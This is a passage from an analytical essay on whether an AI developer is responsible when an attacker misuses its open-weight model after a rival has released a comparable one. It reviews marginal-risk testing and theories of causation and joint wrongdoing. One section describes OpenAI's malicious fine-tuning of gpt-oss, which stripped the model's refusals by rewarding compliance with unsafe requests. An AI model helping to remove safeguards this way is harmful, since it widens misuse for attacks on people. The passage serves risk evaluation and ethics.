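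Under both versions, Meta chooses a "reference class" of comparable models, including other companies' models. In version 2, Meta uses this class to track a new model's progress, anticipate its risks and decide which assessments and mitigations it needs. It also tests the models in the class and includes the results in its public reports. Version 2 does not say that a model is less dangerous because a comparable one exists. It also drops wording from version 1.1 that let Meta consider the mitigations on existing models of the same class when choosing its own. However, the definition of an uplift study is unchanged, so the control group can still have B's model. If Meta uses such a study to decide whether its model would substantially contribute to an attack, a rival's release could still make that contribution look smaller.

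### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published a much more detailed comparison when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Other developers had reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argue that refusal rates are the wrong thing to measure, because a determined attacker won't use the model as released. So they tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

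They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. To remove the refusals, they trained the model further and rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost nothing but kept its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to browse the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols in which another model had planted errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in breaking into a system to find hidden text.

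In biology, OpenAI compared its fine-tuned open-weight model with three others, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It also used a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get out of a closed model by evading its safeguards. On OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one benchmark and did worse on the others. It was generally the most capable of the open models. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing.

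The gap was smaller for the released version of gpt-oss, tested without the extra training or web browsing. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored about the same. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, on most of the evaluations, at least one existing open model came close to the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss without any fine-tuning. This is a stronger claim than saying the models were similar as released, because it suggests that an attacker would gain little from expensive fine-tuning of gpt-oss compared with downloading a rival model. One exception was a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which gpt-oss did significantly better than its open competitors both before and after fine-tuning.

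The cybersecurity tests compared gpt-oss only with o3, not with other open models. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss was weak in this area. Without hints, neither model solved any of the exercises on simulated networks. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. These results are over a year old, and we can learn little from them about the models an attacker could download now.

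The comparison is biased in both directions. The team did not fine-tune the rival models, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. But it also compared the models only on test scores, which may have understated what gpt-oss added. The team acknowledges that models may also differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune, which could matter to an attacker. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. A larger rival with the same score is not comparable for someone who can't afford the hardware to run it.

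According to the paper, its findings "contributed to our decision to release the model", but they were not the only factor. OpenAI asked two questions. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, the level at which OpenAI considers that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached that level even with OpenAI's own training methods. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, and OpenAI concluded that it would not.

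OpenAI could say that its model was below its own danger threshold, so it did not have to rely only on the excuse that others had already released comparable weights. That threshold is partly comparative, since High capability in biology means giving novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift". The gpt-oss decision is no precedent for A's harder case, in which a model reaches High capability when rivals have already published models that do too.

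### Scrutiny by distance from the frontier

In a framework written for Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, Tse and colleagues recommend comparing an open model with existing tools and proprietary models. They consider the added risk minimal if the model only replicates what is already cheap and accessible. The scrutiny it needs then depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that equals them needs standardised evaluations, and one well below them needs only lighter measures, such as a simplified evaluation.

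Comparing a new model with the best closed models saves effort on harmless models, but it is a poor guide to what an open release adds. Attackers often get less from a closed model than from equally capable open weights, because the closed model's filters stay on. In the July exploit test, Kimi K3 ran arbitrary code on none of the tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. If Kimi K3 was typical of open models, an open model that succeeded on five tasks would give attackers a capability they could not previously download, even though it would be well below the best closed models. The best closed models also keep improving, so a model that would have needed an audit last year might get only a light check this year without being any safer.

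The framework has other rules that limit this problem. It requires developers to test what an attacker could extract by tampering with a model, and it sets a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones with the same abilities. If a model crosses one of the framework's red lines, such as those for cyber or biological attacks, the developer should suspend its release, and the framework makes no exception when a rival has crossed the line first. Developers should also retest a model when they materially change its training, its tools or the way they release it. Tse and colleagues say that developers often need to decide which release channel to use rather than whether to release at all, and they cite Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example. A would then have to compare open publication with both controlled access and not releasing the model.

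### How small additions accumulate

Each release in a series can pass a marginal-risk test even though the series as a whole makes the world much more dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, since more models come out each year. It concludes that decisions to release open weights should not depend on a comparison with the previous open release.

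Suppose a release is acceptable if it adds no more than 10% to the risk left by the one before. If the risk starts at *r* and every release uses the whole allowance, the risk after *n* releases is *r* × 1.1ⁿ. After twelve releases, it is about 3.1 times its starting level. A 5% yearly chance of a serious attack would have risen to nearly 16%, although no developer broke the rule.

Part of the problem is that the allowance is a percentage of a risk that grows with each release. The first release adds half a percentage point and the twelfth adds about 1.4. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms for a related reason. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Limiting every release to half a percentage point would help, but the risk would still more than double.

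| Releases so far | Yearly chance of attack if each adds 10% to the current risk | Yearly chance of attack if each adds half a point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 7% |
| 8 | 10.7% | 9% |
| 12 | 15.7% | 11% |

These figures assume that defenders do nothing. If they reduced the risk by 5% after each release, it would grow by a factor of about 1.7 over twelve releases instead of 3.1. They would have to reduce it by about 9% each time to keep it level. So the objection shows that the test provides no protection if defences fall behind, but not that risk must rise.

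A might reply that its release added nothing, and that twelve releases that each add nothing also add nothing together. This reasoning is correct, but A would find it hard to show that its release added nothing. The confidence intervals on some of the tests that Wallace and colleagues used were several percentage points wide, so a developer could easily mistake a small increase for none. The comparison can also go out of date quickly. SecureBio's tests of gpt-oss left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking because both came out after its analysis was complete. A developer that claims to have added nothing can therefore often show only that it added too little to detect, and Glover's bandits show why such small additions should still count. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of releases reaches a dangerous level without any obvious jump, a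 danger that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares to boiling a frog slowly.

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement to estimate the risk in a world where nobody uses language models, then calculates how much the models add. If developers A and B both had to use this baseline, neither could cite the other's release to make its own look harmless, and twelve small increases in risk would be measured together as one large increase.

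A fixed baseline gets harder to estimate as time passes. Attackers and defenders now both use language models, so recent incidents no longer show what would happen without them, and older incidents may be a poor guide because other conditions have changed too. A fixed baseline can also forbid too much. Suppose B's weights have already pushed the risk past the limit and A's would add nothing. A fixed baseline would still stop A from publishing, and the public would lose the benefits of A's model without becoming any safer. The moving baseline avoids this mistake, which is why it appeals to people who care about consequences.

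The other remedy is a cap on the total risk from all open releases. This would let A publish if its release really added nothing, as long as the total was still below the cap. But somebody has to estimate the total across companies and countries and divide up what remains under the cap. If the cap allows a 20% increase and each release adds 10% to the current risk, the first developer can publish but the second cannot, because its release would bring the increase to 21%. Developers would therefore have a reason to hurry. Nobody can bring the total back down by recalling weights, so once it passes the cap, the regulator must either block later releases that add even a little risk or raise the cap.

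## The view that contributing to a harm is enough

The families in A's case might not care how much marginal risk A's release added. The attacker used A's weights, and what he would have done with B's is hypothetical. On this view, A is responsible because its weights helped cause the deaths, regardless of what he would have used instead.

Defenders of the view have to explain what "being part of" a harm means. They can't use the but-for test, because it implies that A is not part of the harm in either "Already public" or "Both used".

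### Where the but-for test goes wrong

The fault is clearest in "Both used". Under the test, neither release is a cause of the deaths, although the attacker needed one of the models to carry out the attack.

Lewis's chains of dependence give the right answer about the assassin who fires first, but they also count too many things as causes. Sartorio (2003), in *The Causal and the Moral*, imagines a runaway train heading for a man stuck on the tracks. Somebody flips a switch and sends it down a side track, which rejoins the main line before it reaches him, and the train kills him. The train is on the side track because of the flip, and once it is there, the death depends on its being there. So the chain makes the flip a cause of the death, though it only changed the route. We would be just as reluctant to call the flip a cause if the wind had flipped the switch and the train had squashed an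 apple, so our reluctance isn't just reluctance to blame someone.

Sartorio argues that flipping the switch contributed no more than leaving it alone would have. She proposes that if something caused an effect, its absence would not also have caused that effect.

The person at the switch is a better comparison for a website that happened to list A's model above B's than for A itself. A could say that the attacker would have attacked the hospital anyway and that its weights only gave him another route. But A's release supplied the tool he used, and it is hard to see how A would have killed anyone by withholding the weights. Still, Sartorio offers her principle as a constraint on theories of causation, not a definition, so satisfying it doesn't prove that A's release was a cause.

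### Wright's NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the best-known replacement for the but-for test in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). He calls it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition was a cause of a result if it was a necessary element of a set of actual earlier conditions that was sufficient for the result. To apply the test:

1. List the conditions that actually held before the result.
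2. Pick out a set of them that was enough to produce it.
3. Take away the condition you are asking about. If the rest of the set is no longer enough, that condition was a cause.

Under the NESS test, *c* caused *e* if some set *S* of actual earlier conditions contains *c* and is sufficient for *e*, but *S* without *c* is not sufficient. The but-for test requires *c* to be necessary for the result, whereas NESS requires only that *c* be necessary for the sufficiency of some set, which Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, call weak necessity. They trace the idea to John Stuart Mill.

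The story of Robinson illustrates the difference. His island floods and he drowns because 51 people, including Tom, each shovel a load of garden waste into the lake. Suppose 40 loads would have been enough. Robinson would have drowned without Tom's load, so it fails the but-for test. But Tom's load and any 39 others make a sufficient set, and that set would be insufficient without Tom's load. Tom is therefore a cause of the drowning, and so is each of the other 50 people.

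| Variant | Is A's release a but-for cause of this attack? | Is it a NESS cause? | Is B's release a NESS cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already public | No | Yes | No, because the attacker never used B's weights |
| Months later | Yes | Yes | No, because B had not yet published |
| Both used | No | Yes | Yes |
| B follows A | Yes | Yes | Only if the attacker used B's weights as well |

In "Both used", the attacker, the unpatched flaw and A's weights form a sufficient set without B's weights, and the set is no longer sufficient if A's weights are removed. The same reasoning applies to B's weights. In *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility* (1987), Wright calls such conditions duplicative causes and gives the example of two fires that merge before they burn down a house. If one fire arrives first and destroys the house, it is a pre-emptive cause and the other fire is not a cause.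 In "Already public", A's release is like the fire that arrives first.

In "B follows A", A would be a cause of the deaths even if the attacker had used only B's weights. A's release was part of a set of conditions sufficient for B's release, and B's release was part of a set sufficient for the deaths.

Pre-emption creates a difficulty for NESS too. Suppose the set contains B's public weights, the unpatched flaw and an attacker determined to use whatever model he could get. That set looks sufficient for the deaths, and it looks insufficient without B's release, so NESS seems to count B as a cause even though nobody opened its files. Barry and Øverland make this objection with a standard example. Bill and Ben each throw a rock at a window. Bill's rock breaks it, and Ben's flies through the hole. Barry and Øverland think NESS makes Ben a contributor, which they find extremely implausible.

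Wright would reject that verdict on Ben, because he says a condition is a cause only if all the other conditions in the relevant causal law were also present. Ben's rock had to hit the window to break it, and it didn't. Likewise, B's weights could not have shut down a network until somebody downloaded and ran them, and nobody did.

That reply depends heavily on what "sufficient" means. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, call Wright's work the most successful and influential in the area, but challenge him on pre-emption and on the kind of sufficiency he needs. If a set is sufficient whenever the laws of nature guarantee the result, a backup that was certain to succeed may qualify. If the set must also have produced the result through a completed causal process, the definition relies on the idea of causation it was supposed to explain. This problem matters for a theory of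 what causation is, but it matters less to the families, who can learn from the attacker's computer which model he ran.

### What Frankfurt-type cases show

A could accept that its release was a cause and still argue that nobody is to blame for what nobody could have prevented. Harry Frankfurt attacked a similar idea about actions in a 1969 paper. In a case of this kind, Jones decides to kill someone. Unknown to him, Black also wants the victim dead and is ready to force Jones to do it if Jones shows signs of wavering. Jones never wavers, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the killing, but he still seems blameworthy because Black played no part in what he actually did.

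If that is right, A cannot clear itself just by saying the deaths were unavoidable. In one respect its position is worse than Jones's. Black would have made Jones himself do the killing, but A was free not to publish, even if holding back would not have saved the patients.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, include this kind of freedom in a formal account of responsibility. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if she chose autonomously, her conduct was a NESS cause of it, and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. A seems to meet all three conditions, unless holding back would have been an unreasonable sacrifice. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), which asks when an AI system could itself be responsible, calls theirs the most influential formal account but disputes its use of NESS.

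Frankfurt's argument is much less help in showing that A is responsible for the deaths. Jones kills the victim himself, but the patients died because somebody else decided to attack a hospital. For a closer parallel, suppose that an investor would have forced A to publish if A had hesitated, but A published eagerly without any pressure. A would be responsible for publishing. We would still need another argument to show that it was responsible for what the attacker then did, and theories of complicity are attempts to supply one. Frankfurt's argument applies well to the attacker himself, who would be no less guilty if another hacker had been waiting to take his place.

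Sometimes, though, it does seem to matter that nobody could have prevented the outcome. Suppose a man sees a child drowning and doesn't bother to attempt a rescue. Neither he nor anyone else knows that sharks in the water would have stopped him. Most of us would blame him for not trying, but not for the child's death. We might explain this by the difference between acting and failing to act, in which case A, who acts, would not be excused. Sartorio thinks that what would have stopped the rescue also matters.

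### Responsibility without causation

Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, imagines two workers at a chemical plant where a leak is about to cause an explosion. They can prevent it only if both press the buttons in their separate rooms at the same moment. They have no time to contact each other, but both know what to do. Each independently decides to keep reading his magazine, and the plant explodes.

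Her argument, put in terms of the first worker, runs as follows:

1. He is responsible for the explosion. If he weren't, neither would the other worker be, and two people's bad conduct would excuse them both from a harm that they could have prevented together.
2. Now suppose that a machine controls the second button, and it jams. The first worker's failure to press his button did not cause the explosion, because pressing it would have achieved nothing.
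3. It makes no difference to what he caused whether a person or a machine left the second button up.
4. So his failure did not cause the explosion in the original case either, and he is responsible for something he did not cause.

Sartorio still thinks that the failure to press both buttons at once caused the outcome. That failure occurs if either worker fails to press, and each worker is responsible for it because it was due entirely to their bad conduct. On her view, you can be responsible for an outcome only if you are responsible for something that caused it, but that cause may be a group's failure to act.

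"Both used" has a similar structure, except that the patients would have lived only if A and B had both held back, rather than both pressed the button. So even someone who insists on the but-for test, and concludes that neither release caused the deaths, could hold both developers responsible for failing to hold back together. Sartorio believes that some cases involving actions work this way, though her argument here concerns omissions.

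Sartorio thinks that a mechanical failure, such as the jammed button, excuses the first worker from responsibility for the explosion, though not for failing to try, whereas another person's bad conduct does not. Applied to replacement excuses, this suggests that A looks more like the worker with the jammed button if the attacker could have found the same flaw with an old textbook, but not if he could have found it only because B had wrongly published its own weights. Derek Parfit seems to have denied that this difference matters morally. Wright, however, makes a similar distinction for compensation in *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* (2022), limiting damages only where the loss would have occurred without anybody's wrongful conduct.

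People who use NESS will resist step 2. The leak and the first unpressed button were enough for an explosion, so they can say that the worker's failure was a cause even when the other button jammed. Braham and van Hees therefore keep the traditional view that responsibility requires causation. Sartorio replies that this counts far too many omissions as causes. On this view, staying on the beach would have caused the child's death even if the water had contained a concrete wall and explosives along with the sharks. She suspects that any omission would count as a cause of anything that happened later, so that she could have killed a friend's plant in Argentina by not carrying an umbrella in Wisconsin.

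The first step is a bigger problem for A, because it assumes that both workers behaved badly. A worker who can see that his colleague has walked out has little reason to press a useless button, and in "Already public" A could see that B had already published. Whether A was wrong to publish in those circumstances is in dispute, so Sartorio's argument cannot settle it. It also matters whether B did wrong. If B published before anyone could have known that such models were dangerous, its release is more like a jammed button, and A has a better excuse.

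### The chance of becoming part of what happens

Barry and Øverland reject NESS as an account of contribution and propose looking at the harm in fine detail instead. If the 51 people shovel at different times, the first 40 loads drown Robinson and the last 11 contribute nothing to his death. If they all shovel at once, each contributes roughly 78% of a load, and the rest of the waste is surplus.

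This detail shows who contributed, but it doesn't explain why Tom should have kept his waste out of the lake. Barry and Øverland suggest that he had a reason not to shovel because he might become part of the set of conditions that actually drowned Robinson. Its strength depends on how bad the outcome is and how likely he is to be in that set. With 51 people shovelling and 40 loads needed, his chance is 40 in 51. If one load were enough, it would be 1 in 51.

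The same test can be applied to the earlier example, in which the chance of a deadly attack is 10% and A's marginal risk is one percentage point. If an attacker is equally likely to choose either developer's model, A's weights have a 5% chance of being used in a deadly attack. If there were ten equally attractive models and the total risk stayed at 10%, the chance for each developer would be 1%, even if the marginal risk of one more release were zero. So on this proposal, a replacement weakens A's reason to hold back but doesn't remove it.

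Barry and Øverland do not think it matters how many people must contribute for a harm to occur. If it took all 51 to drown Robinson and everyone knew this, each might be as much to blame as someone who drowned him alone. By the same reasoning, A could not excuse itself by pointing out that the attack also needed stolen passwords and a careless hospital administrator.

They also argue against sceptics, who think Tom has no reason to hold back. Suppose someone could still save Robinson, but only by placing a significant burden on each person who was shovelling. It seems fair to place a much larger burden on them than on a passer-by. Sceptics must deny this, or explain why people who had no duty to stop should have to bear more than anyone else. Sceptics can more easily explain why we feel Tom did something wrong. We associate shovelling waste into a lake with floods, and in real life we are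 seldom sure that an act will make no difference.

The proposal treats overdetermining a harm as easier to justify than doing one that would not otherwise have happened. Barry and Øverland think Tom may shovel waste into the lake to save another person's life if Robinson will drown anyway, but not if Robinson would otherwise live. Tidying a friend's garden is not a good enough reason, even if Tom is unlikely to be in the actual set. Neither is digging up precious stones and keeping all the profit. A would likewise need a serious reason for its release. Better security for hospitals might qualify, but a lead over its competitors probably would not.

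A could object that the discussion concerns people who do harm, while it merely enabled someone else to do it. Barry and Øverland limit their proposal to doing harm, which typically involves an unbroken causal process from someone's act to the victim's injury. In one of their examples, Susanna phones an arsonist and delays him. She affects how and when the house burns down, but she does not burn it down. A did more than Susanna, since the attacker used what A supplied, but the attacker's decision still came between the release and the deaths. So the proposal does not apply directly to A, and an extended version might give A a weaker reason to hold back.

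### Published criticism of the proposal

*Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) agrees that scepticism needs an answer but doubts that causation can provide it. It applies the proposal to the philosopher Shelly Kagan's example of a shop that orders 25 more chickens each time it sells 25. Suppose the shop sells 67 in a day, and every buyer knows all this. No single purchase makes a difference, since the shop would still have ordered 50 more chickens if any one buyer had stayed away. Barry and Øverland can still give the first 50 buyers a reason not to buy, because those purchases help trigger the orders. They can't give that reason to the last 17, who know that their purchases don't. The article finds this hard to accept, since there seems to be something wrong with voting for an evil politician even when you know your vote will play no part in his victory.

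A second objection is that the reason against the act is too easily outweighed. When the chance of being in the actual set is small, even modest benefits could justify the act. Barry and Øverland object similarly to Kagan, who tells people to weigh the chance that they will make a difference.

The third, deeper objection is that even if it is wrong for a group to drown Robinson, it does not follow that each member acts wrongly by being in the group. On the counterfactual account, Tom did not harm Robinson, though one could say that he made a difference to exactly how and when Robinson died. With large harms such as climate change, an individual's difference may be too small to matter. For example, if Mary takes her petrol-hungry car for a joyride in the desert, she might raise the temperature of a drought by a minute fraction of a degree and make countless people imperceptibly thirstier.

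A's contribution to the deaths is nothing like Mary's, because the attacker relied on A's model to break into the network. But the difference that A made in "Already public" could still be trivial. With B's weights, the attacker might have used slightly different code and cut off the same patients a few minutes later, which would not matter to their families. So a defender of the contribution view has to say that being part of how somebody was killed matters in itself, rather than rest the case on small differences of detail. The case of the assassin who fires first is good evidence for this, though it will not persuade anyone who already thinks that only making a difference counts.

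### Weights that nobody used

In "Already public", B may have taken less care than A, and the attacker may have chosen A's weights only because the file was smaller. On the contribution view, A still contributed to the deaths and B did not. It seems unfair for so much to depend on which file a stranger chose to download.

Most defenders accept the result but deny that it clears B of blame. Sartorio imagines that she and a sniper fire at her enemy at the same time, and only the sniper's bullet hits him. She is responsible for trying to kill him but not for his death. Although B was not trying to kill anyone, it could likewise be responsible for a reckless release but not for these deaths. Barry and Øverland can add that if each developer's weights were equally likely to be used, both developers had equally strong reasons not to publish and differ only in what happened afterwards.

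One could try to extend Sartorio's argument to hold B responsible for the deaths as well. The patients would have lived if both developers had held back, so B shares in the failure to do that. But A's release already explains how the attacker got his tool, so there is less need to explain the deaths by a joint failure. The extension might also make every developer whose model could have served as a backup responsible, including those whose weights no attacker ever downloaded.

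In practice it may be hard to tell whether B's weights contributed to the attack. If the attacker tried B's model first, got nothing from it and moved on, B contributed nothing. If he used it to choose the hospital and then used A's model to break in, both contributed.

### Too many contributors

NESS also has the opposite problem, because too many things count as causes under it. The attacker needed electricity, a graphics processor, a website that hosted the weights and somebody who had taught him to program. Each of these belongs to a set of conditions that was sufficient for the attack and would not have been sufficient without that condition. If contributing is enough for responsibility, everyone who provided one of these things seems to be responsible for the attack.

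Wright answers that NESS is a test of causation, not of responsibility. The missing horseshoe nail in the nursery rhyme was *a* cause of the kingdom's fall, even though it sounds absurd to call it *the* cause. To hold somebody liable, he also asks whether her conduct was wrongful and whether any other principle relieves her of responsibility. The electricity company did nothing wrong by supplying power. Braham and van Hees's other conditions also excuse some contributors, such as someone who had no reasonable alternative. Braham and van Hees also decide whose conduct to judge before the analysis begins. When a neighbour breaks a promise to water your plant, for example, this excludes remote candidates such as the Queen of England, who also failed to water it. Some of the acquittals therefore come from how they set up the case, not from their theory.

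Wright also requires that the wrongful aspect of someone's conduct contributed to the harm. In one case he discusses, a hotel lacked the fire escapes required by law, and a guest died in a fire. The court did not hold the owner liable, because the evidence showed that the guest would not have used a fire escape. Suppose that A's only fault was that it did not train its model to refuse dangerous requests strongly enough. If the attacker would have stripped out stronger refusals in a few minutes, that fault did not contribute to the deaths, although the release did. If A was at fault for publishing the weights at all, its fault did contribute.

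So a better version of the view is that contributing to a harm through one's own fault is enough to be responsible for it. This excludes most of the people whom the original view wrongly held responsible, including those whose contributions were too small or ordinary for anyone to expect them to hold back. But it also lets A use B's weights to argue that it was not at fault. A still cannot cite them to show that it had no part in the deaths, but it can say that publishing its own weights was reasonable because B's were already public. Whether that is true depends on what A's release was likely to achieve and what A knew about B at the time.

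## The view that the developers do wrong together

If A can defend its release by pointing to B's, B can do the same. In "Both used", each developer can truthfully tell the families that the patients would have died even if it had not released its weights. If this defense works for one developer, it works for both, and neither did anything wrong, even though the patients would be alive if both had withheld their weights.

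The problem comes from four claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true:

1. An act is wrong because of a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it.
2. Given what the other developer did, neither release made a difference to the deaths.
3. If neither developer acted wrongly because of the deaths, there is nothing to criticise in how the two of them made the deaths possible.
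4. There is something to criticise, because both could have held back and the patients would then have lived.

The first two claims imply that the deaths do not make either developer's action wrong. Together with the third, they imply that there is nothing to criticise, which contradicts the fourth.

A sceptic can reject the fourth claim and blame only the attacker. Shelly Kagan would question the second when developers are unsure of each other's plans, because each release then has some chance of making a difference, though Julia Nefsky has criticised his argument. Most of the debate is about the other two claims. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, rejects the first, as does Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*. Parfit (1988), in the unpublished draft *What We Together Do*, rejects the third instead. Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, and Björnsson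 (2014), in *Essentially Shared Obligations*, also reject the third, but they disagree with Parfit and with each other about what there is to criticise.

### Wrong as members of a group

In the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", Parfit argued that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts. Suppose two people shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes him worse off, but he would have lived if both had acted differently, so together they harm him. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. On this principle, both releases in "Both used" are wrong.

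The principle also covers people who act one after the other. In one of Parfit's examples, X tricks him into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. Y leaves him no worse off, but X and Y together harm him, and Parfit says that both act wrongly. "Already public" is similar because B's weights could no longer be recalled when A acted, just as the poisoning could not be undone when Y acted.

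One objection is that a set can include innocent people. Parfit would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but nobody would blame Astaire. Parfit therefore restricts the group who together harm someone to the smallest group that would have spared the victim if all its members had acted differently. Here that group is X and Y, so it excludes Astaire.

The restriction can also exclude the person who does the killing from the group. Suppose Y can save another person's life only by doing something that will also kill Parfit at once, and Y does it because he knows that X's poison is about to kill Parfit anyway. Parfit would have lived if X alone had acted differently, so X is the whole "group", and Y does what he ought to do.

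Whether A belongs to the group that harmed the patients depends on whether A would have published if B had held back. If A would have published anyway, the patients would have lived only if both developers had held back, so A belongs to the group. If A published only because B had, B's restraint alone would have saved them, so B is the group's only member, even if the attacker used only A's weights.

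This seems to let a developer escape blame by always waiting for a rival to release first, but if every developer waited, none would release. The practical difficulty is that any developer can claim after an attack that it was only following a rival, although a release date set months before the rival announced its own would be good evidence against that claim.

In some cases, the rule also fails to pick out a single group. When 51 people shovel waste into the lake and 40 loads are enough to drown Robinson, he would have lived if any twelve of them had stopped, and there are many groups of twelve, all equally small. Parfit noticed the same problem in a case where five people stand on a platform to save a hundred miners although four would be enough, and he said the rule needed a further claim.

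A's case raises a worse problem because it involves a separate wrongdoer, the attacker. The patients would have lived if he alone had acted differently, so the rule, read literally, makes him the whole group and excludes both developers. We could instead count every group from which nobody can be removed, which would include A and B as a pair. But this would also include a hospital technician who could have repaired the flaw that day and had no reason to know about it. Or we could take the attacker's conduct as given and apply the rule only to the developers, but then we would already have decided whose conduct to examine, which the rule was supposed to determine.

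### A wrong that no member commits

Frank Jackson objects to inferring that each member of a group acted wrongly from the fact that the group did. Barry and Øverland quote his view that "the morality of an action depends on the difference it makes". On this view, what A and B did together can be wrong because it made a large difference. But A's release made no difference given B's, and being part of the pair does not make A's own action wrong.

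Parfit later agreed that he had been mistaken, and credited Jackson's work. On his later view, each developer may act rightly while the two together act wrongly. Parfit points out that these claims are consistent, just as people who are each weak can be strong together. B's conduct is part of the circumstances when A asks what it should do, but not when we ask what A and B should do, because together they had an option that neither had alone.

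He pictures the choices as a map on which higher ground means a better outcome. Someone acts wrongly if she could have reached higher ground by herself. In cases of overdetermination, everyone stands on a flat valley floor, and no single step leads upwards. In other cases they stand on a low peak, and a single step makes things worse. A is on flat ground if its release does neither good nor harm. If hospitals would use A's model to find their own flaws, A is on a low peak, because holding back alone would lose that benefit and save nobody.

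This view is consistent, but it gives the families very little. Parfit thinks that only individuals can deserve blame, so if A and B are each blameless, nobody is left to blame. Saying that the pair acted wrongly means only that they would have acted differently if they had known all the facts and done what they ought to. Hitler's parents acted wrongly in the same sense when they had a child.

What A should do in practice depends on what it has reason to believe. Parfit illustrates this with miners trapped by rising water, who are equally likely to be in either of two shafts. Closing the right floodgate saves ten and closing the wrong one saves none, while closing a third saves nine wherever they are. The rescuers should close the third gate, although they can be certain that one of the others would save more. A developer that doesn't know whether its rival will publish may be in a similar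 position. Giving the model to selected security teams might be sensible even if publishing would be better when B publishes and withholding would be better when B withholds. So on Parfit's later view, A can be at fault for how it handled its uncertainty about B, but not for belonging to a pair.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky thinks Parfit gave up too much. Her example is a voter who wants Clinton to win and thinks of her vote as progress towards that result, without supposing that it will decide the election. If someone tells her that it almost certainly won't make a difference, she may retreat to other reasons, such as expressing support or doing her duty as a citizen. Nefsky believes the voter's first view was right, and that an act can help bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens.

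Nefsky avoids counting pointless acts as help by requiring, roughly, that the outcome could still fail to come about at least partly because too few people act in that way. For example, a vote can help a candidate only if the candidate hasn't already won.

Before either developer has published, such weights may stay private, or they may become public because too few developers hold back. A's restraint can therefore help, even if B later publishes and the restraint achieves nothing. This is true even if the developers have no agreement, shared view of the danger or common government. But if B's government has already ordered it to publish, the outcome is settled and A's restraint is pointless from the start.

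Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, argues that this account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that even if we sometimes have a reason to act where we seem unable to make a difference, it can't be the reason Nefsky gives. The question in his title is fair, since A cares about helping because it cares about the patients. If the same patients will die whatever A does, it is hard to say what the help is for. Nefsky's answer is most convincing when the outcome is uncertain. But in that case A's restraint may also have a chance of making a difference, so we may not need a separate idea of helping to explain why A should hold back.

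### What each developer would have done

Pinkert accepts that each developer may act rightly and looks for the fault in how each would have responded to the other. He imagines two factory owners, Ann and Ben, whose waste flows into the same river. Each employs 100 people, and another 100 people fish downstream for a living. Either factory's waste alone is enough to kill all the fish. An owner who produces cleanly while the other pollutes will go out of business. The table shows how many livelihoods survive.

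| | Ben produces cleanly | Ben pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann produces cleanly** | 300 | 100 |
| **Ann pollutes** | 100 | 200 |

Ann and Ben both pollute, and each knows that the other would pollute regardless. If Ann alone switched to clean production, she would put her workers out of a job without saving any fish. Pinkert thinks it would be reckless to demand this of her, so he rejects rules that require people to do whatever would be best if everyone did it. But he also thinks that when people knowingly and needlessly produce a worse outcome than they could have, at least one of them must be open to moral criticism. Ann is at fault because she would have polluted even if Ben had not. Ben has the same fault, and each one's willingness to pollute regardless is why the other could do no better.

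He therefore adds a requirement about people's character. Besides doing what has the best consequences, they should be disposed to do what would be best if others acted differently. If Ann and Ben both met this requirement, each could rely on the other to respond well, and the best choice for each would be to produce cleanly.

Pinkert first proves the result for two people. Suppose they could have done better together, and one of them did not play her part. If playing it would have improved things, she acted wrongly. If it would not have, because the other person would not have responded well, then he has the fault of character. Pinkert then extends the result step by step to any number of people.

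The requirement also avoids blaming the wrong person. If Ann was willing to produce cleanly but Ben would have polluted anyway, Ann is not to blame. On this view, A is not to blame either if it was willing to withhold its weights along with B and published them only because B would not withhold its own.

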